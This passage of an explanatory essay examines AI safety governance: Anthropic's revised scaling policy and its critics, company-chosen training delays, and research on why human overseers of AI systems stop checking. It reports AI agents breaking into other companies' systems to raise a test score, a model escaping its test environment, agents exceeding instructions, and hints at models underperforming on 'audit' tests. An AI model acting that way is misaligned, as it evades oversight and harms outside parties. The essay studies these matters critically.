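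The policy seems to have held when it required moderate sacrifices and given way when it required a very large one. It therefore did more than describe what the company wanted to do anyway, but it was much weaker than a binding rule, and it failed in the situation where people most wanted one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies quoted by Mowshowitz, could remember only one exception to the pattern of companies promising expensive safety measures and reneging once they had to carry them out.

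Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and then invoked the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk. They prefer an openly abandoned promise to one that nobody intends to keep. But they still think losing the promise matters, because deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted more scrutiny while it stood. A report admitting that the risk is too high will not attract as much.

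### Freedom to do nothing

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish Roadmaps and Risk Reports, but it doesn't require them to be good. Karnofsky writes that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing." He argues that a policy could hardly be strict enough to improve a company where nobody cares about safety, because nobody yet knows how to write such detailed rules well. He hopes that companies with committed staff will publish good reports and that outsiders will then press other companies to match them.

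This makes the policy depend on how responsible the people under it feel. The GovAI analysis suggests that Anthropic could have reduced this dependence by promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or by requiring the board to approve every model above a certain level of capability. Anthropic currently sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must submit its reports to outside review only in narrow circumstances. Chris Painter of METR was concerned about losing clear thresholds for a different reason, which is that danger could then increase gradually without ever triggering an alarm.

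Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, thinks public goals are useful but do little to stop a company from changing its mind later. He points out that the old commitments worked because people would be angry if Anthropic broke them. Karnofsky complains that this anger makes companies afraid to correct their mistakes. Both could be right, because fear of criticism discourages good revisions as well as bad ones.

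Anthropic met one early goal from the Roadmap ahead of schedule. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on October 6. Staff evidently worked towards the goal even though it carried no threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and finishing almost three months early could mean that people worked hard or that the goal was fairly easy.

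### People who had relied on the promise

Many of the angriest replies were about what Anthropic's employees had told people. Habryka says that on more than a dozen occasions they described the policy as binding the company to the mast. In one exchange he quotes, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. After the revision, Hubinger said he had only been describing the text, which did state the conditions, and had not claimed it would never change.

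Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and said that employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in presenting it as much more ironclad than it was. He disagreed about the effect on regulation, saying the commitments were meant to make laws more likely by showing that such rules could work. In the discussion of his post, Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had made promises and who had acted on them.

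The commitments had always allowed for revision, and Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitments were binding and failed to correct it. Thomas says that employees could see early discussion of a new approach from January 2025, while people outside the company learned of it in February 2026.

Relying on such a promise could also have made people less watchful. An employee who believes the policy will stop the company at the right moment has less reason to ask when it should stop. Thomas gives some support for this when he says that people treated the original commitments as fixed promises that Anthropic had to stand behind, and that he saw too little discussion of whether they were good for safety. Mowshowitz would presumably reply that breaking the promise also gave people a reason not to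 discuss the new policy's merits, since they could no longer assume Anthropic would follow it.

### A threshold without a pause

The Risk Reports soon tested Karnofsky's claim that people assess risk more honestly when a bad finding has milder consequences. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to expect little from these reports. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, and in it Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming.

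The report's conclusions about the speed of AI research were less certain. Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and this had significantly sped up the company's research. But Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to ai.rud.is, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

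Version 3.0 had been in force for months by then, so admitting these doubts did not risk an automatic pause. That fits Karnofsky's claim, but nobody can check whether the report would have been less candid under the old policy. There were still commercial reasons to play down the acceleration, and tests that the models pass easily leave plenty of room for judgement.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and the company's official position on whether it had met this threshold changed within three months. In an early version of the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points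 out that in a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. He says both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The declaration looks like the kind of candour Karnofsky had hoped for. The threshold is essentially the one the old policy called AI R&D-5. He had said that crossing it under that policy would require a pause or a slowdown, which put pressure on people to say they hadn't crossed it. Version 3.0 requires only that Anthropic pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. The company then declared that it had crossed the threshold based on a forecast, without waiting for proof.

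But the declaration had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it once would have, so it is weak evidence of courage. Companies can also face legal trouble for misleading investors, which gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to disclose a threshold the company might be about to cross. METR independently assessed how AI research was accelerating at Anthropic in October, so the company was not the only judge of its own progress. Applying the threshold to expected progress took judgement, but the policy already required the company to look for this danger.

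### A delay that Anthropic chose

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. He says the company acted "proactively" and that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

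Anthropic delayed training nine months after it had given up its promise to pause. If Amodei's account is accurate, the company's leaders acted on their own initiative. The delay also fits a prediction by Mowshowitz, who wrote in April that he had more hope of a company taking a stand in the present than of it keeping a promise to take one later. The old policy may still have had some influence, because people at Anthropic had learned from it to think of safeguards as a condition for training the next model. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from two months earlier, gave a different reason for wanting to slow down. Amodei had become convinced over the previous few months that AI was advancing too fast for work on its risks to keep up.

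Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but critics wanted much more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It describes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but calls for a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

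A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is plausible, but it wouldn't rule out a real delay that barely disrupted Anthropic's plans.

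Publicity could be part of the explanation. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a useful way to spread good practices, although candidates may exaggerate to please their new employer. Analysts at Fudan University also see Anthropic's safety narrative as a way to strengthen its market position.

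Pleasing investors is a less convincing motive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to pay for safety and indicating that it would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. A month later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. In the same essay, Amodei also asked for new laws, and a chief executive who has just accepted a burden is in a better position to ask competitors to accept it too.

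### OpenAI's pauses and the rules that followed

At OpenAI, most decisions to slow down followed incidents. In July 2026 its agents broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18, after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, the company announced that it was pausing some training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest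 model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Stopping work after an accident can show initiative, since somebody still has to decide that the accident is serious enough. But it shows less foresight than acting on a warning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

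OpenAI's treatment of another model is closer to the case of the engineer with the strange scores. Beaumont reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which made unauthorised behaviour a greater worry. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Having a bar may have helped the researchers get managers to listen, because they could argue that the model fell short of the company's own standard.

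OpenAI was also under strong outside pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations, public warnings from former researchers and a shortage of computing power so severe that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training. OpenAI also announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when they had strong reason to look responsible.

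Some of the pressure came from staff. The AI Daily Brief reported that over the summer more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that the world lacked the means to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. No company's framework asked employees to sign, so several years of such frameworks had not made all employees passive. But people who sign public letters are probably more active than their colleagues. The signatories also asked for coordination, which suggests they did not think individual initiative would be enough while companies were racing each other.

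By November OpenAI had turned much of its response into written procedure, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Teams have to support their decisions with safety cases. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Researchers with doubts about a future model will have a set time to raise them, in a process that can delay the model. They may also be more inclined to wait for the review or assume the reviewers will find the problem.

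## Do people assigned to oversee AI systems use their own judgement?

OpenAI's new reviews take place before people start using a model. Once an AI system is in use, someone has to watch what it does, and a growing number of laws require a human to do it. Overseers are meant to catch problems the developers did not foresee, so their job depends heavily on initiative. But a law can assign people this job without giving them the time, information or power to do it.

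### What Article 14 requires

The high-risk systems to which Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies include those for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the full text, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), overseers must be able to:

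- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not specify how often overseers must check outputs or object to them. An overseer who overrides nothing for a year may have correctly judged every output of a very good system, or may have stopped reading the outputs.

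The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the systems in Annex III of the Act, which include those for hiring and credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply from August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, so the evidence on oversight comes from older rules, experiments and the way people already supervise AI systems at work.

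### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, people fail to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, they follow the system's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. Suppose an engineer is supervising an AI agent that is tidying up a company's files. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a deleted folder because no alarm went off. She makes a commission error if she approves deleting a folder because the agent calls it unused, even though she can see that somebody edited it that morning.

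*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two well-known examples of people deferring to automated systems. In Skitka and colleagues' 1999 research on flying, people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system, which shows that expertise does not fully protect people from being misled.

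Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is most likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. Overseers who do this are not necessarily lazy. As an invented example, suppose a system makes one mistake in 2,000 outputs and an overseer needs a minute to check each one. She will spend about 33 hours checking for every mistake she could find. If nothing bad happens when she skips a few checks, she will probably skip more, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

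Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much. According to Ben Green, the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

### When an oversight rule protects a bad system

Ben Green collected 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidelines, on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone approve every output. Others let officials overrule the algorithm, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that all these policies share two flaws.

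People are bad at overseeing AI systems. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges have the opposite problem with software that estimates whether a defendant is dangerous. They often overrule it, frequently to detain people it recommended releasing, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The judges used their own judgement, but it made outcomes worse in many cases, so a high rate of overrides doesn't prove that oversight is good.

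Governments usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Finding those mistakes can be harder than making the prediction without the algorithm.

Officials may also adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected if they believe a person will catch its errors. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. It still let judges consult the program when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program's score. Ben Green objects that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that all the court's original doubts apply if it does.

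The oversight rule can then determine who gets the blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The two officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they had not chosen the system. According to Ben Green, the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

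This resembles the delegation experiments, in which people escaped much of the punishment for an unfair decision by having someone else make it. An official who buys a flawed system and assigns somebody to check it can similarly shift blame to that person, perhaps without intending to.

Ben Green's evidence is stronger on the first flaw than on the second. *Loomis* is a clear case of a court relying on oversight to accept a program it distrusted, but it is hard to know how many agencies would have rejected their algorithms without an oversight rule. He also cites an exception to the first flaw, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that any proposed oversight works. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

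### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside in a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core. The operators concluded from another reading that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the designers had left out the gauge, and the managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment where the accident began.

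In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges. A prosecutor later decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

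Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. But her employer had given her a task that people do badly, sitting through hours of uneventful driving and then reacting within seconds. It had also removed a safeguard that didn't depend on her paying attention.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several cancer patients massive overdoses. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish notes that technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already traced the fault by the time the story became widely known. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is public and dramatic from the first day, and when they could in theory have stopped it.

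An overseer who expects to be blamed for failures she had little control over has a reason to be careful, but she might focus mainly on keeping records that show she followed the procedure. Even if the threat of blame makes her more attentive to the system, she still lacks any gauge that the designers left out.

### An experiment with a drone

Elish studied how other people assign blame, while Faas, Uth and colleagues studied overseers' own sense of responsibility when software limits what they can do. For *Don't blame me* (2026), they recruited 274 people online to supervise a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

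A simulated AI system limited which actions participants could select. Depending on their group, they could choose from all six actions or only four, two or one, with the rest shown in grey. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

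People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash, and felt less knowledgeable about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. Participants given only one action made better and faster decisions, but the improvement came from the software, since they could go wrong only by rejecting its choice or running out of time. Cutting the options from six to two did not improve accuracy significantly, perhaps because the software removed actions that people would have ruled out anyway.

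The one-action group felt less responsible, but all four groups held the developer about equally responsible. It is unclear whether the one-action group held the AI system more responsible. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that views of the AI's responsibility did not change, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

A safety lead who can only click "approve" is in much the same position as the one-action group. The experiment suggests that she would feel less responsible for the release than if she had a choice, but also that she doesn't need many options. Adding a second, such as delaying the release, might be enough.

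That second option would have to achieve something, however. Everyone in the experiment could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it did nothing to save the drone. Likewise, a safety lead may be allowed to withhold her signature but see no point in doing so unless someone then reruns the tests.

The tenth video complicates this interpretation because no participant could have saved the drone. Those with several actions to choose from still felt more responsible for the crash, although they had no more power to prevent it than the others. A company could perhaps make its overseers feel responsible in the same way by giving them options that have no effect, and so prepare them to accept blame they don't deserve. But participants with more options had also made more mistakes in the earlier videos, and they may have been thinking of those crashes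 when they answered.

The participants were lay people, the drone was not real, and participants reported their own sense of responsibility on a questionnaire. Professional overseers with a career at stake might feel responsible even with only one button. The software also made the other actions impossible, whereas a legal rule only forbids them, so an overseer who obeys the rule knows she could have acted otherwise. Participants who felt less responsible did not necessarily pay less attention. Participants explained their reasons after each decision, and Faas and colleagues concluded from the answers that people stayed engaged throughout. But they watched only ten forty-second videos, and few real overseers deal with so many events in so short a time.

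### What an overseer needs, and how to test for it

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. They think the first three, which include the causal and epistemic conditions for blame, also make a person morally responsible. Some of the examples in the table come from their paper, and the others come from the cases above.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
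|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what the system does or what results from it | The stop button doesn't work, or everyone ignores objections |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | The control room has no gauge for the water level |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
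| Fitting intentions | A real wish to reduce the risk | A hiring manager must check a system for unfairness but wants only the candidates it ranks highest |

If this is right, overseers who can't be held morally responsible can't be effective either. A company that puts an operator in a moral crumple zone then both treats the operator unjustly and lacks a working safeguard. Article 14 covers overseers' knowledge and power to intervene fairly thoroughly, but not whether they want to intervene or what their employer rewards.

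Checking whether a company meets such conditions is difficult. Langer and colleagues compare two approaches. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much, or whether there is a stop button. A checklist audit is cheap, but a company could satisfy the first item with one slide in a training course. The auditors of the Nimrod safety case were satisfied with paperwork in much the same way.

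The other approach is to watch overseers at work and count how many of the system's errors they catch. This measures what legislators care about, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system. It is also harder when errors are rare. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs and an overseer sees 200 a day, about four days in five will contain no mistakes, so the tester would have to plant some.

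Some duties also have no agreed right answer to test against. For example, people define fairness in several ways that a system can't satisfy at once, so two competent overseers could disagree about whether an output needs correcting. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept explanations a company thinks up afterwards. They suggest combining the approaches, such as by testing overseers directly where a checklist gives no clear answer.

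### Approving what a coding agent does

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Each request was supposed to make testers decide whether to allow a command, but after many requests they seem to have got into the habit of approving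 without deciding.

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it caught. In the earlier example with invented numbers, people were just as likely to notice a danger when the rule missed it. Here they were less likely to, so the human check added very little to the automated one.

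Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Still, users' behaviour outside the experiment is consistent with this result. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

The same users were much more critical of the agent's plans for a piece of work, rejecting 39% of them. They may often have wanted something different rather than seen any danger, but they must at least have read the plans. Developers have views about how a program should work, and rejecting a plan changes what happens next. A request to run one more routine command gives them much less to think about.

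In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual users and for teams, so the software now checks each command and usually consults a person only when it can't find a safe way forward. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. The experiment did not test whether people review a few serious requests more carefully than hundreds of trivial ones, or even less carefully because they trust the automatic check.

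### Recruiters and bankers with an unfair adviser

Unfair recommendations can also influence overseers who ignore much of the system's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

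One group decided without AI recommendations. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who decided without an AI system somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair system and became a preference for men among those who used the discriminatory one. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

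Yet the professionals did not follow either system blindly. Even when a system rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion (reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. The professionals often used their own judgement, but this did not help them catch the unfairness the researchers had warned them about. They overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences.

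The researchers later interviewed some of the participants, who said they represented their employer's point of view and put the company first when that view conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. This gives limited support to the hypothesis that people act when a rule backs them, because the interviewees were a small group of volunteers. They may have wanted permission to object, or for somebody else to decide when they should.

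EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that checks by individuals are not enough. It recommends training people, giving them clear guidelines on overriding the AI's recommendations, and giving them data on how well they decide. The data would address participants' complaint that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

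### What could keep overseers active

These studies don't prove that oversight has to fail, because most of the people in them had little training, little reason to care about the result, or no feedback on it. Some experienced overseers do much more than approve the work they are shown. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers reviewed finished work and watched agents as they ran, but they also set limits and worked out plans with the agent before it started. This kind of initiative is useful because it prevents some mistakes that they would otherwise have to catch later.

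The developers also took shortcuts. Reviewing a lot of unfamiliar code is hard, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the result as efficient rather than perfect oversight. The sample was small and favourable. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all used the technology heavily.

Training seems to help most when it involves real failures. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at recognising them later. Another method is to make overseers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis will notice when the AI disagrees, whereas one who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Ben Green accepts that such methods can improve decisions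 but doubts they can remove the problem.

Authority to stop a system is necessary too, though it can do harm without good information. The operators at Three Mile Island overrode the automatic safety system and shut off water that the reactor needed. An engineer who doesn't know what an AI agent is doing might stop it halfway through repairing a system and leave that system in a worse state. This is presumably why Article 14 specifies that the AI system should halt "in a safe state".

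Accountability can make overseers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also make them less so. If people have to write a report whenever they override the system, they may let a bad output stand because they can't fully explain what is wrong with it. The engineer with the strange "audit" scores would have this difficulty, since she has only a suspicion at first. To question the model under such a rule, she would have to spend an afternoon on it and argue with her manager, when she could approve it with one click.

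An employer could avoid this by reviewing a sample of approvals as well as overrides, and judging both by what the overseer knew at the time. The overseer would then have to answer for careless approvals as well as careless objections. The extra work would be worthwhile only if she also had enough time to examine the cases properly. Otherwise she would soon learn to write a plausible reason for every decision without doing so.

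## How can rules be written so that people keep thinking and stay answerable?

An employer's rule to review approvals as well as overrides rewards overseers for thinking, provided they have time to think. Legislators and companies have several other ways to make people consider dangers the rules don't list. Each relies on different people to do the thinking and can turn into paperwork.

### Specific rules and broad principles

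A legislature could require frontier AI systems to be "safe and secure", or it could prescribe exactly how to test them for dangerous abilities. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats broad principles and specific rules as two ends of a scale. Specific rules give developers more certainty about their duties and are easier to enforce than principles, but they quickly become outdated and can lead to a box-ticking attitude. Principles adapt more easily and suit cases where the regulator isn't sure what developers should do.

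A principle makes people think because someone has to work out what it requires. An engineer who must show that a model is safe can't easily treat an odd score as somebody else's business, as she could if she only had to run forty tests. But she may do very little if nobody explains what showing safety involves. Jae, one of the interviewees, described this problem when saying that many people "don't know what to test", and people in Boussalis and colleagues' editing experiment did better with detailed instructions. Principles probably encourage initiative mainly among people who already know enough to apply them.

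Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Requirements should become more specific as safety practices mature, and some can be specific from the start. For example, a law can set a reporting deadline in hours but leave the choice of safety tests open.

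This advice depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, that regulators lack expertise and information, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

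Most of the assumptions still look reasonable, but American states have been quicker to let companies write their own frameworks than to build up oversight. A small office like New York's may achieve more by enforcing a few crude rules than by relying on a principle it doesn't have time to apply.

The later move towards rules could also make people less thoughtful. The engineers who devised a good test know what it is for, but newcomers may know only that it is compulsory. A company could reduce this problem by stating each rule's purpose beside it. If it writes in a test's instructions that the results are meaningful only when the model performs as well as it can, an engineer who sees scores drop in a folder named "audit" has a reason to question the test.

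### Making companies plan

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe rules that require each company to study its own operations, identify the hazards and plan how to control them. Such rules are an alternative to prescribing methods or setting limits on results. American food-safety rules, for example, require a meat plant to find the points where contamination could enter and decide how to control and check each one. Coglianese and Lazer think the approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one method to fit all of them and regulators can't easily measure the results.

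AI development meets both conditions. Companies build and test their models differently, and a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of how likely one was. SB 53 is largely a law of this kind, since it relies on frameworks that companies write themselves.

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tested whether such laws work. Fourteen American states had required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution, though some, such as Massachusetts, did not require them to carry out the plan. Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30% over about the first six years, after which she could no longer find a clear effect.

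This is some of the best evidence that requiring companies to think about a problem can change what they do, even if they don't have to act on their conclusions. However, the plants reported their own chemical releases. Studying their waste could also show managers how to save money on chemicals, whereas a company that looks hard for hidden dangers in an AI model may find only reasons to delay a profitable launch.

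The effect may have faded because plants made the easy improvements first, or because managers began to copy the previous year's plan. If copying was the problem, a yearly review of an AI company's framework could also become less effective over time. Requiring different people to write a new analysis whenever the hazard changes might help, such as when a company first lets a model run unattended for days.

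### Making companies explain

In a safety case, a company has to give reasons for believing that the result of its plan is safe enough, as well as setting out the plan. The writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For instance, the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon might depend on the claims that the company tested the relevant skills, that the tests were hard enough, and that the model performed as well as it could.

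The strange "audit" scores cast doubt on the last of these claims. If the company had only a list of required tests, the engineer would have nowhere to report the scores. With a safety case, she could point to the claim they undermine, and whoever signed the argument would have to defend or withdraw it. But this works only if its writers thought to state the assumption that the model was trying.

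*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer can make for a model's safety: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. As models improve, developers can no longer argue that they are incapable of causing a catastrophe, and the remaining arguments are harder to check. The paper also recommends that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. This could correct the fault that the Nimrod Review found in military safety cases, whose writers had set out to show that the equipment was safe, because someone would have to argue the opposite.

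There is still little evidence for AI safety cases because few companies have used them for long. In the most relevant example, Karnofsky says Anthropic staff thought harder about weakening a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in a later report. But a company can also learn to write explanations that satisfy a reader without affecting any of its decisions.

Martino Lena proposes requiring companies to disclose the value judgements they make about their models. The EU's AI Office would keep a public list of the stages in a model's life that require such a judgement, such as deciding when to stop testing. Companies could decide as they liked, but they would have to state what they decided at each stage and on what principle. Because every company would answer the same questions, the Office could see which ones regularly made unusual choices and ask them why.

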